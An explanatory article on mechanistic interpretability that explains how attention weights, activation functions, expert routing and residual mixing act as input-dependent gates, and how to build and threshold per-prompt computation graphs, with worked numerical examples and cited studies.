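# How attention and activation gates change a neural network's connections from input to input

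## Why fixed weights give different connections on different inputs

A neural network turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. Many of the numbers it multiplies by are weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed for every input. Others are gates, which the network computes from each input and uses to multiply the signal on a particular path. A gate near zero blocks its path, and a larger one lets the signal through. Two inputs to the same trained network can therefore pass through quite different parts of it, even though the weights are the same.

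This matters for explaining how a network produced a particular output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, commonly draw the calculation as a computation graph, with parts as nodes and the influences between them as edges. The architecture alone gives a graph that holds for all inputs. A graph that explains one output needs effective edges, which represent the influence one part has on another for that input, after the gates between them have acted.

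### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed description of the kind that generates text. Such a model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. That vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed entry in a learned table, and each layer adds something to it.

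The running total at a position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is simply

stream = embedding + the outputs of all earlier layers at that position.

Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. One is the attention layer, which consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and each add their own result to the stream. A head multiplies the vectors at the current and earlier positions by the same fixed matrix, then adds a weighted sum of the results to the stream at the current position. To compute the weights, the head compares the current position's vector with the vector at each of these positions, then applies a softmax, a function that makes the results positive and scales them to sum to one. Only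 attention heads move information between positions.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time and has many hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream and passes it through an activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The unit then multiplies its fixed output vector by the result, and the MLP adds the resulting vectors to the stream.

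Modern models also normalise the stream before each of these layers. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while the simpler RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. Both then apply a learned scale. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, which complicates tracing edges. If an unrelated part of the model writes a vector large enough to double the divisor, a later layer receives half as much from part A, even though A's output is unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues note that LayerNorm is linear (plus a constant) only if we treat the divisor as fixed.

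At the end, the model multiplies the last position's stream by one more matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP, again provided that the final divisor stays fixed.

### From the architecture's graph to the edges on one input

All parts add to a shared stream, so a later part takes in the output of every earlier part. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of an earlier layer by the input weights of a later one and call the product "virtual weights", a fixed matrix that links the two layers as if they were adjacent. The resulting graph is dense. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, a 2024 paper on removing parts from models, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2, a small, much-studied model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Of these edges,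 28,512 run from one head to another. Each pair of heads in different layers has three edges because the later head uses the stream in three places, once for the vectors it copies and twice for the comparison that sets its attention weights.

That count ignores token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a separate node for every part at every position, which raises the average to about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small on short prompts that ask the model to complete a sentence with a name, and to about 25.7 million for the larger Llama-3-8B. All prompts of the same length share this graph, so it cannot show differences in how the model handled them.

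Fixed weights give different connections on different inputs because gates multiply them by values that depend on the input. Baldi and Vershynin (2023), in *The Quarks of Attention*, use "gating" only for multiplication, and observe that when one unit's output multiplies a connection's weight, the connection's new weight is the old weight times that output. In their analysis of the transformer, attention weights gate the connections from the value vectors to a head's output. A ReLU can be described the same way, as a linear unit multiplied by a second unit whose output is 0 or 1.

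Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, go a step further and write attention and MLPs in one form:

output = Σ (gate computed from the input × value).

An attention head's output is a sum over positions. Each term is the vector at that position, multiplied by a fixed matrix and by an attention weight, which acts as the gate. An MLP's output is a sum over hidden units, and each term is the unit's fixed output vector times its activation. Tracing an edge through a hidden unit also requires splitting its activation into terms. With ReLU, the activation is the unit's weighted sum times a gate of 0 or 1, and the weighted sum has a separate term for each earlier part of the network that wrote to the residual stream. In both kinds of layer, an effective edge is a fixed weight times a gate.

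Suppose part A feeds unit B through a fixed weight of 2, and A has the value 3 on two different inputs. Something else in the input sets the gate to 0 on one input and 0.9 on the other (to one decimal place).

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed weight from A to B | 2 | 2 |
| Gate | 0 | 0.9 |
| Effective edge (weight × gate) | 0 | 1.8 |
| Amount B receives from A | 0 | 5.4 |

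A and the weight are the same in both columns. A graph of input 1 should leave this edge out, and a graph of input 2 should probably keep it.

When a path passes through several gates, their values multiply, so one closed gate blocks the whole path. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) shows this for plain ReLU networks, where the output is exactly a sum over paths, and each path contributes its input times the weights and gates along it. One example in the paper is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, which has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 paths. If an input switches on two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second, only 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 paths are open. The units that are on and the weights that join them form what the paper calls the active sub-network for that input.

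Lakshminarayanan and Singh also tested how much of what a network learns lies in its gates. They took the gates from a trained image classifier, held them fixed, and trained a new set of randomly initialised weights with them. The new network did as well on unseen images as an ordinary one, whereas gates from early in training gave worse results. They conclude that almost all of the learned information is in the gates. This is a strong conclusion to draw from experiments on two small image datasets, and it may not hold for language models, but the results do suggest that a large part of what training produces is the pattern of which paths open on which inputs.

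Large models now also have gates at coarser scales. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that activates 49 billion of them, about 3%. Each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to a few of them. An expert has no effective edges at the position of a token it doesn't receive.

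Even the plain running sum is no longer universal. In the standard design, an earlier layer's output reaches every later layer with the same weight, so the stream itself contains no gates. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the single stream with several parallel ones, which the model mixes at every layer:

new streams = B × old streams + C × layer(A × old streams).

Here A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C spreads the layer's output back over the streams, and B mixes what the streams already contain. The model computes all three partly from the current contents of the streams, so they differ from token to token. A vector written at layer 5 therefore passes through different mixing matrices for different tokens before it reaches layer 30.

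Attention Residuals, another recent design, gates the connections between layers directly. Each layer takes a softmax-weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs instead of an equal-weight sum (*Depth Memory*, 2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a full-scale language model that uses a version of this with layers grouped into blocks of eight. It justifies the design with trials on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, in which the change lowered the training objective's error by about 0.017 and raised several benchmark scores by three to five points. Such designs are harder to interpret. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of multi-stream models, points out that most existing interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not transfer directly. For such models, a graph that accounts only for attention weights and activation functions omits some of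 the gates.

### Three meanings of "an edge from A to B"

An edge from A to B can mean that the architecture contains a path from A to B, that A supplied some of B's value on this input (A's contribution), or that B would change if someone altered A and ran the network again (A's causal effect). On input 1 in the table above, the path exists but the contribution is zero, so those two meanings are easy to tell apart. Contribution and causal effect are much easier to confuse, because A's contribution looks like how much B would change if A were removed.

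Using a component's contribution to predict the effect of removing it assumes that the gates keep their current values. In a real intervention, the gates can respond and may undo the change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy model of this. An output y is the sum of a main part x and a backup. Normally x equals the input u and the backup is 0, but if x takes any other value, the backup switches on and supplies u. If u is 5, then x is 5, the backup is 0, and y is 5, so x contributes the whole output. If x is then set to 0, the backup supplies 5 and y stays at 5, so removing x has no causal effect on y. If the backup were frozen at 0, y would drop to 0, as predicted from x's contribution.

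Something close to this happens in trained models. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts and measured how every later layer responded. The response was strongest when they replaced a middle layer, where the later layers restored roughly 70% of what the favoured token's logit had lost. If a middle layer contributed 10 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 3. Part of the recovery came from later attention layers whose contributions grew, and the rest came from late MLPs that had been lowering the same token's logit and now lowered it less.

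A part of the network can also affect what B receives without supplying any of it. In the table, a part other than A set the gate. It supplied none of the 5.4 that B received on input 2, but a change to it that closed the gate would remove all 5.4.

It is less clear how often the two measures disagree in practice. Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each part of a model feeds the gates of later layers, without altering the model, and then cut those connections and measured how much worse its predictions became. Across models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between score and damage within a layer was between 0.72 and 0.96, so observation is evidently a decent guide to which parts matter for text in general.

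A graph of one prompt is a worse guide to which parts matter for a particular task. Chen and colleagues also used prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer with the name that occurs once, and compared them with similar prompts in which no name repeats. Without the repetition, parts in layers 2 to 6 that earlier interventions had tied to the task appeared among the credited sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often. The frequency hardly changed for parts in the first layer, which received high credit with or without the task. Chen and colleagues suggest that these parts act like a constant offset. A graph of one prompt would show them as major sources but would not show that they appear on every other prompt as well.

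The two kinds of graph also differ in size. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) traces predictions back through everything that fed into them and finds that a single prediction draws on hundreds of components, while removing a handful is enough to change it. Both figures describe the same computation, and either kind of graph could reasonably be called "the" graph of that prediction, so anyone who publishes one has to state what its edges represent.

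To graph a network's computation on one prompt, a researcher records the gate values in the MLP and attention layers, freezes them so that contributions add up, and keeps the edges with the largest contributions. The graph doesn't show what determined the gate values, so the researcher still has to find those causes. They also have to test the graph by changing the network's activations and check which edges recur on other prompts.

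## Reading the gates in MLP layers: on, off and nearly off

An MLP's gates are easiest to read when its activation function is ReLU, because each gate is then exactly 0 or 1. Let x be the vector that enters the layer, W1 the matrix that computes the hidden units' weighted sums, and W2 the matrix whose columns are the units' output vectors. The layer then computes

output = W2 D(x) W1 x,

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit whose sum is positive and a 0 for every other unit. (Many layers also add a constant, or bias, to each unit's sum, and D(x) multiplies that as well.) Only the mask D(x) varies from input to input, and the entries of the product W2 D(x) W1 are the effective edges from the layer's inputs to its outputs.

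A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show what the mask does:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

| | Input (3, 1) | Input (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in unit 1 (x1 − x2) | 2 | −2 |
| Sum in unit 2 (x2 − x1) | −2 | 2 |
| Diagonal of D(x) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Edge from x1 to y | +1 | −1 |
| Edge from x2 to y | −1 | +1 |
| Contributions of x1 and x2 | 3 and −1 | −1 and 3 |
| y | 2 | 2 |

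The weights and the output are the same in both columns, but each edge changes sign from one column to the other. The network computes the absolute difference |x1 − x2|, so raising the larger input raises y and raising the smaller one lowers it. If we leave out the mask and multiply W2 by W1, the path through unit 1 cancels the path through unit 2 and both edges come to 0, as if y depended on neither input.

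The mask doesn't show how close a unit is to switching. The points (3, 2.99) and (2.99, 3) both give y = 0.01, but the first has the same edges as (3, 1) and the second has them reversed. A unit switches only as its sum passes through zero, when it contributes almost nothing, so the edges change abruptly while the output barely changes. Researchers should therefore record each unit's sum along with its gate. A tiny change to the input could remove an edge through a unit with a sum of 0.01, but is much less likely to remove one through a unit with a sum of 50.

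A network with several hidden layers has one mask per layer. To combine them, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, 2020) run the input through the network, note which units are on, replace the matrix rows of the other units with zeros, and multiply the matrices together. The result is one affine map (linear plus a constant) from input to output. This map holds as long as every unit that is on keeps a positive sum and every unit that is off keeps a negative one. For the small network at (3, 1), both conditions reduce to x1 > x2.

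### Activation patterns and regions

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, define an activation pattern as an assignment of "on" or "off" to every hidden unit in a network. An activation region is the set of all inputs that produce one such pattern. The small network has two regions, one on each side of the line x1 = x2. Hanin and Rolnick prove that activation regions are always convex, so if two inputs share a pattern, every input on the straight line between them shares it too, and the same edges hold all the way along. (In a transformer this applies to a single MLP and the vectors that enter it, because attention and normalisation add gates of their own.)

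Many conceivable on/off patterns never occur. Two units could have four patterns, but in the small network they can't both be on, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive. Sattelberg and colleagues give another example, in which one unit is on when x + y is above −1 and the other when x + y is above 0, so no input can turn on the second without also turning on the first.

Researchers often use "linear region" to mean the same thing as "activation region", and Hanin and Rolnick warn against this. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function, whichever units it uses. For example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so it has one linear region. It has two activation regions, because the first unit is on when x is positive and the second when x is negative. A graph with only x and y as nodes would have the same edge of 1 on both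 sides of zero, but a graph that includes the hidden units would change, so tracing a computation through its units requires activation regions. Several activation regions can also form one linear region when an entire layer is off, because the output is then constant. For most settings of the weights, though, the numbers of linear and activation regions are very similar.

### How many regions there are

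Each unit in the first hidden layer switches along a flat boundary, which is a straight line if the network has two inputs. With m units and n inputs, these boundaries divide the input space into at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. Three units and two inputs give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, one fewer than the eight conceivable patterns.

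In later layers the boundaries bend. A second-layer unit takes its input from first-layer units, and its boundary changes direction wherever it crosses one of theirs, because an edge leading into the unit appears or disappears there. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) draw an example in which three first-layer units make 7 regions and the bent boundary of a second-layer unit cuts through six of them. This makes 13 regions, whereas a fourth straight line could make at most 11. With this bending, the maximum number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

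Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a network typically has, as opposed to how many it could have. They proved that for networks with random weights and at least as many units as inputs,

average number of regions per unit of volume ≤ (T × number of units)ⁿ / n!

where n is again the number of inputs. T depends on how steeply the units' sums change with the input and how tightly their biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula, so as long as T stays moderate, ten layers of 20 units should have no more regions on average than one layer of 200. The reasoning is simplest along a straight line through the input space, where a new region begins only when some unit's sum crosses zero. One unit can create many regions only if its sum swings back and forth across zero many times. Random weights rarely produce such swings, and training seems to have difficulty learning them.

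Their experiments suggest that training does not change the number of regions much. A network with 96 units, in three layers of 32, had roughly 96 regions along a line through the space of handwritten-digit images, even when they randomised some of the training labels. They also trained the same architecture to memorise random labels for points in a plane. The number of regions in the plane began near 96²/2 = 4,608, as the theory predicts, and rose by only a small factor as the network memorised more points.

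Gaines and Bi published exact counts in 2026 that fit this well. They trained small networks with four inputs to separate three clusters of points and listed every region. The last column below gives the result of the one-layer formula for the same total number of units.

| Hidden layers of 16 units | Units in total | Regions counted (average) | One layer with as many units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
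| 2 | 32 | 42,243 | 41,449 |
| 3 | 48 | about 223,000 | 213,053 |
| 4 | 64 | about 624,000 | 679,121 |

The number of regions in the deeper networks stays within 10% of the flat count, so depth does not substantially increase the number of regions in these networks.

Gaines and Bi also proved that a region has on average at most 2n neighbours, however large the network is. Crossing into a neighbouring region switches exactly one unit. In the four-layer networks above, an average region had 7.85 neighbours, so only about 8 of the 64 gates could be the next to switch. Regions that contained training data tended to have more neighbours than average, so for a typical real input, probably more than 8 gates could be the next to switch.

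What a network learns can still change the number of regions a good deal. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the memorisation task with the same three layers of 32 units and counted the regions inside a fixed square. The count started at about 1,151 and rose to 4,229 when the network had 500 random points to memorise. With 10,000 points it fell to about 41, and the network failed to separate the classes at all. Hanin and Rolnick had noticed a similar failure on their hardest version of the task. A low count can therefore mean that training failed rather than that the network found a simple solution.

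The training objective also affects the number of regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted regions on a plane through three images. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, an ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and an accuracy of 80%. The same encoder trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of each image, had 8,080 regions and an accuracy of 76%. This pattern does not always hold, since on handwritten digits one label-free method had more regions than one of the supervised methods. The count near the training data can also fall late in training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes earlier work in which a fairly sudden drop coincided with better resistance to adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to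 cause an error.

All of these networks are tiny by the standards of language models. For one layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 units, a common size in small transformers, the formula allows more than 10⁷⁰⁰ regions. That is too many to list, and almost none will ever contain an input that comes from text. But a per-prompt graph requires only the pattern at each token position of one prompt, which can be recorded in a single run of the model.

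### Units that are almost never exactly zero

Most current language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU instead of ReLU. These functions multiply a unit's weighted sum z by a gate that rises gradually from 0 to 1. For SiLU the gate is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and for GELU it is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Weighted sum z | −7 | −2 | −0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
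| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GELU | about 0 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 1.95 |
| SiLU | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.19 | 1.76 |

A ReLU unit with an input sum of −2 outputs zero, so it is absent from the graph. With SiLU, the same unit adds about −0.24 times its output vector, and the analyst has to decide whether that is small enough to count as absent.

Whether a unit is on is better judged by comparing a threshold with its activation, the gate's output, than with the sum that enters the gate. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines a GELU unit in a small model trained on children's stories. The unit's sum averages −2.0, rises to between 3.5 and 3.9 on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", and falls to about −7 on "is" and "are". Both extremes are informative about the text, but GELU maps −7 to almost zero, so the strong response to "is" doesn't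 reach the rest of the network. When the sum is at its average, the unit outputs −0.05, which is larger in magnitude than its output on "is".

Most recent models complicate this further by giving each unit two weighted sums. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up language models, describes the SwiGLU layer as still the most widely adopted gated design and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. The layer computes

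output = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) × W_up x),

with the multiplication done unit by unit. A unit's activation is thus a gate value times an "up" value, and the up value is a plain weighted sum that can be as large as it likes. (Both factors depend on x, so anyone who traces an edge through the unit must also choose what to freeze.)

A unit with a small gate value can still contribute to the layer's output, because its activation is the gate value multiplied by the up value. A unit with a gate value of 0.05 and an up value of 40 has an activation of 2. Another with a gate value of 1.5 and an up value of 0.1 has an activation of only 0.15, so ranking the two by gate value would put the unit with the smaller activation first.

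Yin and Li (2026), in *SGA-Sparse*, measured how choosing units by gate value affects accuracy. They ran an unmodified Llama model with 3 billion parameters and kept only 15% of the units in each MLP for each token. When they chose the units with the largest gate values, average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks was 9.8 points lower than when they chose those with the largest up values. After they continued training the model on 10 billion tokens of text with the selection switched on, choosing by gate value was 1.5 points better. Training can therefore make gate values indicate which units matter, but in an ordinary model they are a bad guide. Engineers are interested in gate values because they want to skip computing the rest of the layer. A researcher who has already run the model has the product of the gate and up values and should use that instead.

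### How many units a token needs

The idea that only a few units are active per token comes largely from ReLU models. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) studied T5, a text model, and ViT, an image model in which they had replaced GELU with ReLU so that they could count zeros. Before training, about half the units were on, as expected with random weights. After training, on average only 3.0% were on for a given input in T5-Base (about 92 of the 3,072 units in a layer) and 6.3% in ViT-B16. Wider and deeper models had lower percentages, though the number of active units still rose with width.

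Li and colleagues also tested whether the sparsity reflects structure in the data. They trained the image model on random labels, and in every layer fewer than 10% of the units were on. They suspect that training itself pushes activations down. If so, sparse activity is not evidence that each active unit stands for something recognisable.

These percentages don't apply to smooth activation functions. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports no sparsity for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with SiLU. Switching to ReLU for fine-tuning made 80% of the activations zero, but the model was no longer competitive. Using a random mixture of activation functions during training avoided most of this loss in performance.

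For models without exact zeros, we can instead measure how many activations we can set to zero before the model gets noticeably worse. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* for the Gemma3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their top-p rule keeps just enough of a vector's largest entries by absolute value to make up at least a fraction p of its total absolute value, and sets the rest to zero.

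Suppose the activations are 6, −3, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, whose absolute values add up to 10. With p = 0.9, the rule keeps 6 and −3, whose absolute values add up to 9, and drops the other three of the five entries, for a sparsity of 60%. With p = 0.95, it also keeps 0.6, and the sparsity falls to 40%.

Szatkowski and colleagues tested a range of values of p, applying the rule with the same p in every layer and measuring accuracy on nine standard tasks. They define a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original performance. They measured this separately for the vector that enters the MLP, the gate values, the up values and the product of gate and up. The figures below are percentages for models before any instruction tuning.

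| Model | Product of gate and up | Gate values | Up values | Input to the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| Gemma3-27B | 74 | 53 | 42 | 51 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 52 | 28 | 31 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66 | 40 | 52 | 54 |

The product of the gate and up values tolerates the most sparsity in every model tested. This agrees with Yin and Li's finding, because a unit can be dropped safely only if the product of its two values is near zero. The gate values alone usually tolerate no more sparsity than the plain input does, although one might expect them to be the sparsest.

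Larger models generally tolerate more sparsity. In the Gemma3 family, the critical sparsity of the product rises from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 59% at 4 billion, 69% at 12 billion and 74% at 27 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family it doesn't rise steadily with size: it is 71% at 3 billion, 61% at 7 billion and 66% at 32 billion. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute this to the uneven growth of the family's layer sizes. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised critical sparsity from 74% to 84% in the largest Gemma3 model but lowered it from 71% to 60% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

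The task also makes a large difference. Models tended to tolerate more sparsity on tasks they were good at, but there was no clear rule. For LLaDA-8B, a model that produces text by filling in masked tokens over repeated passes, the critical sparsity of the product was 51% on a pronoun-resolution test and 83% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one dataset may not suit another. It may also not suit a single prompt, since a model can keep 99% of its average accuracy and still get that prompt wrong.

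These figures aren't comparable with the 97% of silent units in T5, so they don't show that modern models are much denser. Li and colleagues counted units that were exactly zero, which can be removed without changing the output. Szatkowski and colleagues measured how many units can be removed from a model that had not been trained to run without them. When Yin and Li trained Llama models to run on 15% to 25% of their units, average accuracy was only 0.2 to 2.7 points below that of the originals.

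Even when critical sparsity is high, removing negligible units makes a graph several times smaller but still far too large to read. Gemma3-27B has 21,504 units in each of its 62 layers. Dropping 74% of them leaves about 5,600 per layer for every token, or nearly 350,000 in the whole model.

### Few units per token, many units overall

Even if only 3% of a layer's units are on for each token, the other 97% still matter, because different units are on for different tokens. Wild and Anderson (2024) show this in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*. They trained a six-layer ReLU transformer with 32,768 hidden units per layer and counted the units that were on for one token, for at least one token in a sequence of 512, and for at least one token in a batch of 8,192.

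| | One token | One sequence | One batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Last layer | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

In the last layer, about 980 units are on for any one token, but different tokens switch on different units, and more than 31,000 are on at least once over a batch. Half of the units that are on anywhere in a sequence are on for no more than 0.6% of its tokens, or about 3 out of 512. The first layer has slightly more units on per token, but they are largely the same ones from token to token, and most of the layer is never on.

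A per-prompt graph with a separate node for each unit at each position needs nodes for 3% of the last layer's units per position. If the graph instead has one node per unit for the whole prompt, a 512-token prompt would need nodes for 58% of the layer. Merging positions to simplify the graph may therefore bring in most of the layer, and it also loses the information about which token switched on which unit.

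Even with smooth activation functions, a stable percentage of units above the threshold doesn't mean the same units stay above it. As LLaDA-8B fills in a text, the number of units above the threshold stays fairly constant from one pass to the next, but Szatkowski and colleagues found that the set of units drifts steadily away from the initial set.

Some units do seem to be unused. In the first layer of Wild and Anderson's model, 84% of the units were on in the first batch of training and off by the end. To test whether such units still mattered, they took all the units in the model that were off in one batch, 5% of the way through training, and held them at zero from then on. Accuracy was unaffected, but performance collapsed when they held the same number of randomly chosen units at zero. Researchers can safely leave units like these out of every graph of the model.

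Li and colleagues, however, found no dead units in the first layer of T5-Base, where 99% of the units were on for more than 1% of about 410,000 token positions. The larger sample can't explain the difference, because a unit that is on 1% of the time would almost certainly be on at least once in 8,192 tokens. Width may partly explain it, since Wild and Anderson's layers are more than ten times as wide. Sample size does matter for the rarest units. The least active unit in T5's first layer was on about 0.001% of the time and would most likely have appeared dead in a single batch of 8,192 tokens.

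### Experts that are off by design

Mixture-of-experts models route each token to a few experts, and the routing gate is exactly zero for the rest, with no threshold needed. Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of the 128 experts in a layer for each token, and a graph can omit the other 120 at that position with no loss of accuracy. Each chosen expert is an ordinary gated MLP with many small activations, so deciding which of those to omit still requires a threshold. Szatkowski and colleagues found that these experts tolerate about as much sparsity as dense models do, and some individual experts a good deal more. Routing gates need the same care as a ReLU near zero, because if the eighth and ninth experts have almost equal scores, a slight change to the input can swap them and remove all the edges through the replaced expert at once. It therefore helps to record the scores of experts that narrowly missed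 selection.

### Choosing a threshold

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as dropping every activation below 0.1 in absolute value. This fails when many small activations push in the same direction. Suppose one unit adds 5 to the logit of the next token, and 1,000 others each have an activation of 0.01 and add 0.01 to the same logit. Together the small ones add 10, twice as much as the large one, but a threshold of 0.1 would drop them all. The top-p rule does better here because it uses the total. With p = 0.9, it would have to keep most of the small activations to reach its target.

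Szatkowski and colleagues compared top-p with top-k, which keeps a set number of units, and max-p, which keeps every unit whose activation is at least a given fraction of the largest. Top-p and top-k gave very similar accuracy at the same sparsity, while max-p was worse in some settings. They prefer top-p because one value of p works reasonably well across models of different sizes, whereas k has to be chosen separately for each.

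Top-p has its own weakness, because a single enormous activation can satisfy the rule alone. If one unit has an activation of 1,000 and 10,000 others average 0.01, the total is 1,100, the large unit makes up 91% of it, and p = 0.9 drops everything else. Language models contain such massive activations. In the gate values of Gemma3-27B, a few layers were far sparser than the rest, and Szatkowski and colleagues suspect massive activations as the cause. The problem is usually visible in a plot of the number of units kept in each layer. Keeping the outlier in the graph and applying the rule only to the remaining units fixes it.

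All these rules rank units by activation alone, but a unit writes its activation times its output vector into the residual stream. A unit with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 5 therefore writes more than one with an activation of 3 and an output vector of length 1. For a graph, it makes sense to multiply each activation by the length of the unit's output vector before ranking.

A researcher can reasonably start with p around 0.9 and adjust it after checking the result on the prompt in question. The most direct check is to add up the output vectors of the kept units, each multiplied by its activation, and compare the sum with the layer's true output. If the two differ noticeably, the threshold is too strict, even if every dropped unit was tiny. The researcher should also set the dropped units to zero in all layers at once, run the model again and see whether the logit of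 the predicted token changes, because errors too small to notice in one layer can build up across sixty layers. A unit that stays at zero in this run contributes nothing, though a different intervention might still switch it on.

A threshold that is too lenient is harder to notice because it produces no error. The usual sign is that graphs of unrelated prompts contain nearly the same units, most of them with activations close to their average over ordinary text, so comparing the graph with one or two from unrelated prompts is a quick check. Building the graph at two nearby thresholds, say p = 0.88 and p = 0.92, also helps. If a conclusion about the prompt holds at only one of them, it reflects the choice of threshold more than the model's computation.

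## Reading attention weights as connections between tokens

An attention head's gates are its attention weights, and each one controls a connection between two token positions. Let x_i be the vector that enters the head at position i, after normalisation. The head multiplies it by one fixed matrix, W_Q, to get a query, and by another, W_K, to get a key. It scores each position j, from the start of the text up to i itself, by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key. A softmax then turns the scores into weights:

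score_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

A_ij = exp(score_ij) / Σ_k exp(score_ik).

Here d is the number of entries in a query, and k runs over every position that i can attend to. The table of all the weights A_ij is the head's attention pattern. Two more fixed matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head adds to the residual stream at position i:

output_i = Σ_j A_ij × W_O W_V x_j.

Elhage and colleagues observe that the four matrices work in two pairs that we can study separately. W_Q and W_K form the QK part, which determines where the head attends, and W_V and W_O form the OV part, which determines what it copies from there. For a given attention weight, the vector position i receives from position j depends only on x_j, so two later positions that give j the same weight receive the same vector from it.

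In an attention head, the effective edge from position j to position i is A_ij W_O W_V, where the attention weight A_ij is a single number and W_O W_V is a fixed matrix. The head therefore has only one gate for everything it copies from j, often 64 or 128 numbers, whereas every hidden unit in an MLP has its own gate. A weight of 0.3 scales all of those numbers by 0.3, whether or not they are relevant to the prediction. A layer with 12 heads has 12 of these edges between each pair of positions, and the layer adds their outputs.

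### A two-token example

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, and its OV part turns their vectors into the numbers 1 and 5. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the first token's weight is about 7.39 / 8.39.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Value | 1 | 5 |
| Contribution (weight × value) | 0.88 | 0.60 |

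Token 1 has 88% of the attention weight but supplies only 60% of the output of 1.48. If token 2's value were 10, it would contribute 1.19, more than token 1 does. If its value were −5, it would contribute −0.60, but the minus sign would not show in its weight because attention weights are never negative.

The weights also depend on one another. If we add a third token with a score of 2, the weights become 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The edge from token 1 loses almost half its strength, although neither token 1 nor the receiving position has changed. This can't happen within an MLP layer, because a ReLU unit's gate depends only on that unit's own sum. Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between the scores.

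### Paths through several heads

A head in a later layer can pass on a vector that an earlier head has copied, and the attention weights along the path multiply. For example, if position 2 attends to position 1 with weight 0.5 in an early head, and position 3 attends to position 2 with weight 0.8 in a later one, the path from 1 to 3 has a weight of 0.4. It carries x_1 multiplied by both heads' OV matrices. If another path between the same positions, through the same two heads, has a weight of 0.1, the two weights add up to 0.5.

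Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern (the product of the two heads' patterns) and its own OV matrix (the product of their OV matrices). For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. They often see individual heads that attend to the previous token but not ones that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do this.

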